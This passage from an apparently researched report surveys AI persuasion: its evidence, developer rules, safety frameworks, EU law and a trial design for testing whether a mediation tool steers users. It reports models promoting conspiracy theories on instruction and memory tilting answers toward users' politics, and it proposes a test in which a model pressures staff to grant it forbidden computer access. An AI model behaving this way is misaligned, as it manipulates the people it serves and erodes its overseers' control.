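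Rivalry may also change what persuaders aim for, rather than just cancelling out their efforts. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models a political elite that can spend resources to shift public opinion. An elite with no rival prefers an evenly divided public, because it then has to move only a few people to win a majority for whatever it wants next. If a rival may soon take over, an even split is risky because the rival could win the majority back just as easily, so the elite has a reason to build a larger majority that is harder to reverse. Competition can therefore reduce polarization, but partly by encouraging whoever is in power to entrench opinion.

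Sceptics also expect people to discount sources they distrust. That works when people know about a bias, since warning people that a chatbot was politically slanted made it less persuasive. Knowing only that a machine wrote something seems to give little protection. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, and Tomaino found that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI.

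### The hopeful case

*Just the facts* and the other debunking experiments showed that the same ability can correct mistaken beliefs. Simon mentions that it could also help people quit smoking. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI persuaders could leave citizens better informed because they supply so much information. That depends on whether people can take the information in and how accurate it is compared with whatever it replaces. Much ordinary political advocacy is already selective or misleading.

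The evidence that AI makes people better at reasoning for themselves is weaker. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that people had fewer false beliefs after talking with an AI but showed no lasting improvement in telling true claims from false ones. If that is typical, people will need an honest AI each time they encounter a new false claim, so the benefit depends on who controls the AI and what it says.

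### What would change their minds

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a long relationship with an AI influences people differently from a single conversation. Inherited wariness protects people best against strangers, and friends and partners can probably influence us much more. No campaign has ever had time to befriend every voter, but an AI companion does. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) argues that a companion could be more persuasive than an ordinary chatbot because it knows its users intimately and they are attached to it. Ibrahim and colleagues add that an AI that always agrees could gradually weaken the friendships that would otherwise limit its influence.

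*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) provides some evidence that repeated conversations can change beliefs. After a month of conversations with an AI that behaved as if it wanted a relationship, people's belief that AI is conscious had risen by 4.9 points. One conversation produced no clear change. But people may take an AI's friendly behavior as evidence that it is conscious, so the result may not apply to opinions on other subjects, such as tax. In a study by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed participants' views, although the chatbot was a general assistant that seldom raised the subject.

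A better test would give volunteers an AI companion for six months and randomly choose some of the companions to argue openly for a policy every week. Researchers would measure the volunteers' views again ten months later. A single conversation leaves an effect of about 2 points after that long. If 26 conversations with a trusted companion left an effect of 20 points, sceptics would have to accept that scarce attention protects people less than they thought. If the effect was only 3 points, the worried side should doubt that relationships make persuasion much more powerful.

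The claim that rival persuaders cancel each other out depends on their having equal access to persuasive AI. Researchers could ask each company's model to argue both sides of 100 political disputes and measure how far each argument moves people. Roughly equal results would give less reason to fear the companies, but if the models consistently argued better for their makers' interests, such as light regulation of AI, people who rely on competition should worry more. Fundraising records could also show whether small charities gain as much from persuasive AI as large ones.

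It remains unclear whether defences will keep pace with persuasion. Kokotajlo compares the two to weapons and armour, because the balance between those has shifted several times over the centuries. Velez and colleagues are fairly optimistic, because they think a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and open persuasion is easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers. Hackenburg and colleagues are less sure, because their participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

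One way to find out would be to repeat the same experiment with each new generation of models, having a strong model argue for something false while the listener has an ordinary assistant to check its claims. If the assistant kept protecting people as the persuaders improved, Linch's case for drastic concern would be weaker. If it protected them less with each generation, optimists would have to explain how honest AI could correct errors as fast as dishonest AI spread them.

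None of these tests involves people who have power to give away. Researchers could test the takeover premise by having a model spend several weeks trying to get trained staff to approve something their rules forbid, such as wider access to a company's computers. If staff kept refusing even as models improved, that would be good evidence for the sceptics. If they regularly gave in, that would be reason for alarm even if no chatbot had ever changed the result of an election.

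## Rules and tools that limit AI persuasion

Most people who want to use a chatbot to persuade somebody have to use another company's model, so that company's instructions to the model are an early limit on AI persuasion. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their instructions. OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec in October 2026, and Anthropic released what it calls a constitution in January 2026.

### What developers ask of their models

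OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the company's guidance around five values, including honesty and human agency. GPT should be objective by default on contested questions. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. For example, a user who has spent a month complaining about codes of conduct should still get a balanced answer when he asks whether they work.

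OpenAI ranks instructions by authority, and when two conflict, the higher-ranked one applies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists the levels, from highest to lowest, as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules bind everyone, but users can override user-level rules. Objectivity was a user-level rule in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, which Mowshowitz lists rule by rule in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

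OpenAI commits in its *Model Spec* (2025) not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the October rewrite left these commitments unchanged.

OpenAI uses "human agency" to mean people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. For example, GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually want as a decision the user has made.

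Anthropic's *Claude's constitution* compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people with opposing views. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself. Where the evidence is clear, it should say so plainly. It may change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It should encourage people to think for themselves instead of relying on it.

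Anthropic and OpenAI want similar behaviour but pursue it differently. Anthropic generally prefers good judgement to strict rules because rules can fail in unforeseen situations, and it accepts that relying on judgement makes a model less predictable and harder to evaluate. OpenAI relies more on explicit rules, and Mowshowitz thinks the October rewrite widened this difference. He also complains that many of the rewrite's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model what to do in hard cases.

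### "Persuade my brother to change his vote"

Suppose Ruth asks GPT to write a message that will persuade her brother to vote for her candidate. The Model Spec's default of objectivity doesn't prevent this, because she has explicitly asked for one side. The red line on manipulation still applies, and she can't waive it. The February 2025 version also had a rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. It allowed ordinary persuasive writing about politics but not messages designed to exploit a particular person's weak points. GPT could therefore write an honest case for the candidate's hospital policy, but it should refuse to write a message that exploits the brother's panic about losing his job.

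GPT may have information about that panic because Ruth mentioned it in an earlier chat. The October version has a new section on such background information, which KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes in detail. GPT should not use a fact merely because it is available, and a fact that is appropriate in a private reply may be inappropriate in a message to someone else. In OpenAI's example, a woman once told GPT that she was pregnant. When she later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, the draft must not mention the pregnancy.

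Claude would probably write much the same message, but for different reasons. Anthropic's rules on honesty and manipulation cover what Claude itself sincerely tells people. A one-sided letter that Ruth has asked for is not a lie by Claude, because both of them know it is meant to persuade. If she wants help manipulating somebody else, Claude has to weigh the harm case by case. It should refuse to write a message falsely telling the brother that his polling station has closed, but an appeal to family loyalty is harder to judge.

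The answer changes if the brother talks to Claude himself, as he might if a campaign ran it as a chatbot. Claude would then be the persuader, so the ban on manipulation would apply to it directly.

Both documents are much better at preventing lies and threats than at preventing the selective use of facts. Either would allow a letter that gives four true points in favour of Ruth's candidate and none against. They also apply to one conversation at a time. A campaign could request 100,000 letters to 100,000 brothers separately, and no single request would look like large-scale manipulation. The company would have to monitor accounts to notice the pattern.

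### Whether the models comply

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. In the same few days that OpenAI published the new text, the Princeton project found that ChatGPT's memory tilted its answers slightly towards the user's party. KIberblick suggests asking the model why it personalised an answer, since the Spec requires a full and accurate reply. That is worth trying, but a model that tilts its answers without being told to may not be able to report doing so.

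*SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six companies, using language models to judge whether answers followed the developers' behavior guidelines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% against Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% against OpenAI's Model Spec but did worse on some key points, including avoiding political manipulation. In the main comparison, each company's own model did the judging, so the audit could miss blind spots the judge shared with the model it judged. Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced these models and rewritten the documents.

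Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories are a more direct test. Claude Opus 4.6 came out shortly after Anthropic released its constitution, yet it promoted conspiracy theories when the system prompt told it to, whereas GPT-5.2 mostly did not. A company's published rules are therefore a poor guide to how its model will respond to such instructions.

The rules also leave a gap around the companies' own interests. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, presents an article in which Shany and a co-author ask how Claude's expected loyalty to Anthropic fits with its commitment to being a source that people can trust. The question could arise when a user asks Claude to compare itself with a competitor, or when a researcher wants help with a critical study of Anthropic. They credit Anthropic for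 publishing the constitution, which lets outsiders raise such questions.

One of OpenAI's rules deals with slower kinds of influence. Since October 2025, a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties" has discouraged language that could isolate users or make them emotionally dependent on the model. This is the rule most relevant to the fear that people will trust an AI companion more than their friends. But it applies only to OpenAI's models, and anyone can download an open model and retrain it without such a rule.

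### Company safety frameworks

Developers also publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It rated each model low, medium, high or critical, and OpenAI would not release a model still rated high or critical after safeguards. For persuasion, a model counted as medium if it wrote about as persuasively as an ordinary article, and as high if it matched a large political campaign. GPT-4o was rated medium.

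In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of abilities it tracks. It now tracks an ability only if the resulting harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

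Dropping the category is partly defensible. False beliefs spread slowly and people can often correct them, so persuasion fits the new criteria badly. An ability test before release also can't show how many people a campaign will reach, which seems to matter more than how well its chatbot argues. But the alternatives mostly apply after release, and they work only on models that OpenAI runs and on misuse that it notices. The decision also came more than a year before Hackenburg and colleagues showed that AI out-persuades professional canvassers. That result would not automatically have earned a "high" rating, since persuading someone in a conversation is much easier than running a national campaign, but without the category OpenAI no longer has to decide whether such results warrant one.

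In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, in ways that could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale. Google DeepMind called this threshold exploratory. The wording leaves the company to decide what counts as "substantially".

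The study by Akbulut and colleagues shows how Google DeepMind tests for manipulation. More than 10,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. The researchers measured both how often the model used manipulative tactics and how much it changed what people believed and did. More frequent manipulation did not reliably go with larger changes, so a company that only counted manipulative sentences could misjudge the danger. Results also varied by topic and country, so a pass on health advice is weak evidence about investment advice.

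A threshold like this is meant for a model that could do great damage by manipulating people. A model that moved everybody by one point through honest but one-sided answers would not meet it. Studies of a single conversation also can't show how months of daily use would affect people.

### What the law forbids

The European Union's AI Act is the most important law on AI manipulation. Article 5 has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To show a breach of the main ban, a regulator has to establish four things:

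1. The system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. Their aim or effect was to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. People therefore took a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision caused somebody significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

The regulator does not have to prove that the company intended the harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. This ban also applies only when there is distorted behaviour and significant harm.

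A chatbot that invents evidence to persuade a pensioner to move her savings into a worthless fund would probably meet all four conditions. A chatbot that lies to Ruth's brother about a candidate would meet the first, and perhaps the next two if he changed his vote. The fourth, significant harm, would be much harder to show, because it isn't obvious how one changed vote does such harm or to whom. A regulator would have a better case against a campaign that deceived thousands of voters.

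A chatbot that persuaded a user with 37 accurate claims would not break the rule. A chatbot that changed only the user's opinion would not break it either, because the ban concerns decisions. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions, so they would not by themselves prove a breach. A regulator could come closer to proving one by randomly assigning people to the suspect chatbot or an honest one and recording what they then did.

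The Act also places duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 explains how to meet them. Signatories must assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. This includes the manipulation of leaders by their AI advisers, which Article 5 covers only after harm has happened or become likely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. OpenAI therefore still has to assess manipulation for the European market, even though its framework no longer tracks persuasion. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who fail to meet their duties under the Act.

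Other laws require bots to identify themselves. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires developers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. Since 2019, California has banned the use of bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A second Californian law, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might think they are human.

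These rules cover undisclosed bots like the ones on ChangeMyView. In the EU, a campaign that opens with a text from a person and then switches to an AI would also have to disclose the switch. But disclosure does little to limit persuasion, since an AI can still change the minds of people who know it is an AI. Ruth's brother is entitled to a label showing that he is talking to an AI, but he also needs to know who gave it instructions and what they were.

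### Tools on the reader's side

Rules for developers don't help much against a persuader who ignores them, so some researchers want to give readers tools. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes five. One would highlight misleading rhetoric, and another would track how reliable a source has been. A third would attach corrections to misleading content anywhere on the internet, and a fourth would trace claims to the original evidence. The fifth is a set of public tests of whether AI models are honest, well calibrated and free of sycophancy.

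The rhetoric highlighter would break a text into its explicit and implied claims, fetch the passages the text cites, and look for problems such as loaded language, selective quotation or misused statistics. It would underline only the problems most worth a reader's attention, with a one-line explanation of each. Writers could also use it to check their drafts. Early versions of the checking software exist, but Forethought knows of none that people can use smoothly while they read.

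Cost is one reason. Models process text in tokens, which are pieces of words. Forethought assumes that a careful check takes five calls to a model for each sentence, at 1,000 tokens each. Somebody who reads 30 pages an hour, with 20 sentences to a page, would need

30 × 20 × 5 × 1,000 = 3 million tokens

an hour. At the prices of late 2025, that cost at least $1 and possibly hundreds, depending on the model. Checking six chatbot messages of 294 words, the average length in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, would take about half a million tokens, or at least 17 cents. That is a lot for casual reading but very little for somebody deciding where to put their savings.

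A reliability tracker would collect a public figure's past statements and sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would check the claims against primary sources and the predictions against what happened, then score each type separately. Forethought says that early prototypes exist and estimates the cost at a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person. Vague statements are hard to score, and people might delete their failed predictions or stick to safe, boring ones. Those who score badly would have a strong incentive to attack the tool, sue its makers or set up a rival that rates them more favorably.

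The tool for attaching corrections has the best-developed forerunner, Community Notes on the social network X. Users write notes to correct misleading posts, and a note appears if enough readers from across the political spectrum find it helpful. Software began writing some of these notes in 2025, subject to the same approval. Forethought estimates that checking a short post with a good model costs between 1 and 10 cents, which is very little per reader if thousands of people read the post. A persuasive chatbot, however, writes something different for each person, so there are no other readers to approve a note, and the cost of checking can't be spread across many people.

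Forethought offers designs and cost estimates, but no trial showing that any of the five tools improves people's judgement. The closest evidence is from the conspiracy experiments, where corrective conversations worked well, but a faint underline is much easier to ignore than a conversation. Warnings about biased AI have had mixed results, and a highlighter that flagged too much could make people distrust good arguments.

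The tools also differ in what they can catch. A highlighter could flag a misleading phrase, but it would have more trouble when a message omits unfavourable findings, because there is no sentence to underline. A tool that traces claims to their sources would help with such omissions only if it also searched for the missing evidence. A reliability score can warn people about a politician with a long public record, but a campaign's new chatbot has no record on which to base a score.

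Getting people to use the tools may be harder than building them. Forethought expects that most people won't seek them out, and suggests building them into browsers and social networks or selling them first to journalists, academics and policy staff. It thinks most of the benefit would come from people lying less because they expect to be caught. This could work well on politicians and companies that care about their reputations, but it would do little to stop an anonymous operator who can start again under another name.

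## How to test whether a tool mediates or steers

Ruth and Daniel can't tell from their own conversations whether a mediation tool is neutral. Each of them sees only part of what it writes, and people tend to regard a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased. The developer's published rules don't settle the question either, because models don't always follow them. A developer or outside evaluator can find out more by running the tool on many disputes and checking six things:

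| Step | Suggested pass mark |
|---|---|
| Each party confirms the summary of their view | 95% approve after at most two corrections |
| Each party can state the other's view | Success rate at least 10 percentage points above the control group's |
| The crux passes the test of conditional estimates | Answering it should remove at least 10% of the median pair's disagreement |
| Beliefs move towards the answer where it is known | Accuracy rises at least 5 percentage points more than in the control group, and at least as much as with a written brief |
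| Movement is equal when the sides are swapped | Any lean is smaller than 2 points on a 100-point scale |
| The change lasts | At least half of it remains after a month |

These marks are judgement calls, and evaluators should publish their own before collecting data so that they can't relax them after seeing the results. A good score on one step shouldn't make up for a bad score on another, because a tool could summarise both views perfectly and still push everybody towards a code of conduct. Nobody seems to have tested a tool on all six steps.

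### Comparison groups

The evaluator randomly assigns pairs of people who disagree either to the tool or to one of four comparison groups:

- No conversation. People rate their agreement twice, with the same interval in between.
- A control conversation about something unrelated.
- A written evidence brief. They read a balanced summary of the findings that the tool can draw on.
- A human mediator.

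Comparing the tool with no conversation measures its total effect, including any effect of simply taking part. Comparing it with a control conversation excludes the effect of taking part. This control was especially important in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), which tested six leading models in conversations with 4,088 Americans. Half of the policy topics were about chatbots, and using a chatbot for ten minutes might change someone's opinion of chatbots whatever it wrote, so a quarter of the participants talked to one about travel instead.

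Comparing the conversation with a written brief shows what the conversation adds to the evidence. If people learn just as much from reading the brief, the conversation risks steering them without teaching them more.

The comparison with a human mediator is the hardest to make fair. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) had 164 people play an online seller in a dispute with a customer over a basketball jersey. The AI mediator reduced negative emotion more than the human mediators did and suggested more trade-offs. But the human mediators were novices recruited online, and they earned a bonus only if the parties reached a deal. The customer was also always another AI. The study measured emotions and the value of the deals, so it can't show whether either kind of mediator changed what people believed. An evaluator should hire experienced mediators,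 give them the same information as the tool, and pay them the same amount whatever the outcome.

### Confirming and restating each view

The tool summarises both views, and Ruth and Daniel each approve or correct the summary of their own view. Because a dispute has two parties, a 95% approval rate means about one dispute in ten starts with a summary that somebody rejects. Requiring 100% would be too strict, since people sometimes reject an accurate summary.

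To check that people read the summaries carefully, the evaluator can add a reason the person never gave, such as a fear of lawsuits, to the summary in a random tenth of sessions, then correct it before the mediation continues. If fewer than 80% of people object to the false reason, the approval rate can't be trusted and the developer should try shorter summaries. CONSIDER and other tools ask users to confirm a summary, but nobody seems to have tested their approval this way.

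Next, Ruth writes Daniel's view as he would put it, and he writes hers. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a tougher version in 2011 in *The Ideological Turing Test*, named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human. Libertarians would spend an hour questioning a group that included an impostor, then vote on who the impostor was.

In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) measured how well people could imitate the reasoning of those they disagreed with. They asked 600 people for reasons on both sides of a dispute about veganism, Brexit or COVID-19 vaccines. People who held each view then rated the reasons without knowing who had written them. A reason passed if its rating was at least as high as the average for genuine ones, and between 54% and 71% of the imitations passed.

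The comparison with genuine reasons is essential because some groups are lukewarm even about their own side's arguments. When Brand and colleagues instead counted how often raters agreed or strongly agreed, vegans passed only 32% of the time and non-vegans 71%. When judged against genuine reasons, both groups passed 71% of the time. *A Hawk-Dove Ideological Turing Test* describes a similar pattern in a 1972 study. Supporters of a hawkish foreign policy rejected 16 of 40 statements by doves as too extreme, but they also rejected 11 of 40 by fellow hawks.

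Short, general statements may make the task too easy. *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* reports that American readers couldn't tell genuine explanations of party loyalty from fakes when writers had to write at least 100 words. Most people can therefore describe the other side fairly well without any mediation, which is why passing requires an improvement over the control group. The task should also be about Daniel's own reasons, such as his worry that people become cynical when rules are ignored. People who share his view and have read his interview can compare Ruth's version with his, without knowing who wrote which. Brand and colleagues removed insults before anyone rated the reasons, but an evaluator should leave them in because Daniel would have to read them.

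This exercise can change people's minds by itself. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) asked students to argue for the side they opposed. Those who did so in writing moved towards that side by 0.91 points on a five-point scale, and most of the shift remained about two weeks later. An evaluator should therefore give the exercise to a random part of each group and exclude those people from later measurements of belief. None of these studies used a mediation tool, so we don't know whether mediation makes people better at stating the other side's view.

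### Testing the crux

Before the session, Ruth and Daniel each write down what they think divides them. Afterwards, they give conditional estimates for the tool's crux and for their own suggestions. The evaluator then calculates how much of their disagreement the answer to each question should remove (the question's value of discrimination).

In the study of AI risk by Rosenberg and colleagues, the best question reached only about 5%. But those participants had thought about the subject for years, so 10% is a modest threshold for everyday disputes. The tool's crux should also beat the pair's own suggestions more than half the time, because otherwise the pair could have managed without the tool.

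People may misjudge how they would react to an answer. If an answer exists, the evaluator can reveal it after collecting the estimates and check that the gap closes by at least half as much as the pair predicted. The trial should also include some disputes in which the parties agree on all the facts, because any factual crux the tool reports in those must be wrong. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated these scores for questions that people had developed, but nobody seems to have done so for cruxes that an AI found between two real people.

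### Questions with known answers

We don't know whether unenforced codes work, so Ruth and Daniel's dispute can't show whether the tool leads people towards the truth. The evaluator also needs disputes with known answers, such as whether a past job-training scheme raised wages. The right answers should favour each political side equally often. Some should have come out after the model's training ended, because otherwise the test may measure only memorisation.

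AI debates about COVID-19 raised people's accuracy by about 7 percentage points, so a gain of 5 points over the control group is realistic. The evaluator should also count how many people switched from a right answer to a wrong one, since an average gain can hide many such switches. Rahman et al. and Liu et al. have run similar tests on AI debaters and persuaders, but a mediator needs its own test because it has no side to argue.

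For policy questions without a right answer, Hewitt and colleagues propose using deliberative polls as a benchmark. In these polls, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, discusses it in small groups and questions experts, and the organisers compare the citizens' opinions before and after. Across 65 proposals, people who discussed them with a language model tended to shift their opinions in the same direction as the citizens in earlier polls. People who talked about travel instead showed no such pattern.

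But unlike the polls, the models did not reduce the spread of opinion. It grew slightly among people who talked to a model, though not significantly more than in the control group. An evaluator should therefore report the spread as well as the average.

A mismatch with a poll is a reason to read the conversations, but it doesn't automatically mean the tool has failed, because experts choose what the citizens read, old polls go out of date, and a tool might provide information the citizens didn't have. Hewitt and colleagues also advise against training models to match the polls.

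### How many people the trial needs

Suppose the evaluator wants to detect a difference of 2 points between two groups on a 100-point scale. That is less than a sixth of the immediate effect of the AI persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Suppose also that ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points. The usual formula is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × standard deviation² / difference²

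The 1.96 comes from a 5% test, which gives a false alarm one time in 20 when there is no difference. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, so the trial would detect a true difference of 2 points four times in five. The result is 2 × 7.84 × 625 / 4 = 2,450, or about 2,500 people in each group.

Most of the spread in final ratings comes from differences that existed before anyone talked to the tool. If people's earlier ratings correlate with their final ones at 0.8, the earlier ratings account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variation. An evaluator who adjusts for them needs only 36% as many people, or about 900 per group. Hackenburg and colleagues made this adjustment and also averaged the answers to three questions about each policy, which reduces random error further.

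Even with the adjustment, a trial of 38 people, the size of the first study by Bergen and Kraus, could reliably detect only differences of about 14 points or more. Detecting a 1-point shift, about what eight weeks of covert persuasion produced in the study by Velez and colleagues, would require about 3,500 people per group.

Ruth's and Daniel's changes might also be related because they took part in the same session. If so, they give less information than two people from separate sessions would. Gamba and colleagues found almost no correlation between debate partners' changes. If the correlation were 0.12, the highest value they found, each group would need about 12% more people.

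Experienced mediators are expensive, so the group they work with can be smaller. With 225 people in that group and 900 using the tool, the trial could still detect a difference of about 3 points.

### Swapping the sides

Ruth and Daniel shouldn't always move by the same amount, because if the evidence favours Ruth, Daniel should move further. The evaluator has to control the evidence to separate its effect from the tool's own lean.

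One way to test this is to invent an organisation and write a file of 12 studies about codes in similar workplaces, eight finding that codes help and four that they don't. A second file reverses every result but keeps the same wording and sample sizes. Each pair of people is randomly assigned one of the files, and the tool may use only that file. A neutral tool should move people as far towards the code with the first file as away from it with the second.

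All the numbers in this example are invented. They show changes in support for a code, compared with a control conversation:

| | File favouring the code | Reversed file | Average movement towards the evidence | Lean towards the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written brief | up 6.5 | down 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Tool | up 10 | down 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 |

The tool passes on average movement, because people followed the evidence slightly further than they did with the brief. An evaluator who reported only this figure would recommend the tool. But the lean is half the sum of the two changes, counting a fall as negative:

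lean = (10 − 3) / 2 = 3.5 points

The brief also has a small lean, perhaps because people find it easier to believe that codes work. The evaluator subtracts this lean because the tool didn't cause it, which leaves 3 points. With 900 people in each of the four groups and the same adjustment for earlier ratings, the margin of error is about 1 point. The tool's true lean is probably between 2 and 4 points, so the tool fails the test.

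The tool passes only if the whole range lies within 2 points of zero. Finding no significant lean isn't enough, because a trial with 50 people per group would have a margin of error of about 4 points and could easily miss a lean of 3. Gamba and colleagues applied the same principle when they compared how willing people were to repeat a debate or a writing exercise without pay. They decided in advance that willingness could be up to 5 percentage points lower for debate and still be acceptable. The estimated difference was 1 point, but the data were compatible with a drop of 13, so they did not conclude that debate was as acceptable as writing.

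With 900 people per group, a perfectly neutral tool would pass about 96% of the time. A limit of 1 point might be appropriate for a tool used by millions of people, but testing against it would take about four times as many participants. Each topic also needs its own result, because a lean to the left on taxes and a lean to the right on crime would cancel out in an average.

The trial would have 5,625 participants, with 900 in each of six groups (two with the tool, two with the brief, one with a control conversation and one with none) and another 225 with human mediators. A trial of this size is feasible, since the research on the Habermas Machine had about as many participants.

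A developer should look for obvious faults before paying for it. *Hackathon categories* suggests asking a model the same question with different hints about what the user believes, then having another model score how much the answers differ. Ruth and Daniel's tool should give the same findings whichever of them seems to be asking. The developer should repeat the check whenever the tool's instructions change. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that a feature on X that uses Grok to explain posts leaned pro-life on abortion, and traced the lean to one part of the prompt.

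Nobody seems to have run a mirrored-evidence test on a mediation tool. Costello and colleagues had the same model argue for and against conspiracy theories, but that experiment compared two sets of instructions to persuade. Tessler and colleagues report that bias in the Habermas Machine's statements had no detectable effect on people's beliefs. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the evidence had pointed the other way.

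### Asking again weeks later

After a month, the evaluator asks everyone to rate the statement again, including the comparison groups, because the news also changes opinions. Conversations debunking antisemitic conspiracy theories kept about half their effect for that long. A tool that helps people reason for themselves should do at least as well, so half is a fair minimum for passing this test. Passing doesn't prove that the tool mediated, because the effects of steering can also last.

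About two-thirds of the participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' first three experiments answered the follow-up survey five to ten months later. At that rate, the evaluator would have to start with about 1,300 people per group to end with 900. The evaluator would need even more because earlier ratings predict opinions less well after a long gap. Researchers have followed up with people after persuasion and debunking, but there seems to be no comparable follow-up after AI mediation.

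### Guesses, dropouts and volunteers

Participants may guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. Brand and colleagues give this as one reason to measure what people can do instead of asking how open-minded they are. The follow-up also helps, and swapping the evidence gives some protection because someone who thinks they are supposed to agree with the tool will follow it whichever file is used. This inflates the average movement but mostly cancels out of the lean.

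Dropouts can distort a comparison if the tool drives away people it would not have worked on. In Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments, 3.5% to 5% of people left before giving a final answer, and in two of them the rate differed between groups. They checked their results with a method called Lee bounds. Suppose 960 of 1,000 people finish in the tool group but 920 of 1,000 in the brief group. The evaluator removes the 40 highest ratings from the tool group and recalculates the difference, then puts them back and does the same with the 40 lowest. If the conclusion holds both times, the uneven dropout is unlikely to explain it.

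Relying on volunteers is a harder problem, because we can't calculate how people who refused to take part would have reacted. Tessler and colleagues note that the Habermas Machine learned from 2,110 volunteers, too few of them over 65. It worked equally well for a sample chosen to represent the British population, but they still recommend testing it on particular groups. Even a representative sample includes only people who agreed to join a study, and most of them have nothing at stake in the dispute.

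An evaluator can get closer to real use by working with an organisation that already handles disputes. The organisation could offer the tool to a random half of the staff who report a dispute, and the evaluator could then compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't. The comparison has to include people who declined the offer, because those who accepted may be especially cooperative and might have reached agreement without the tool.
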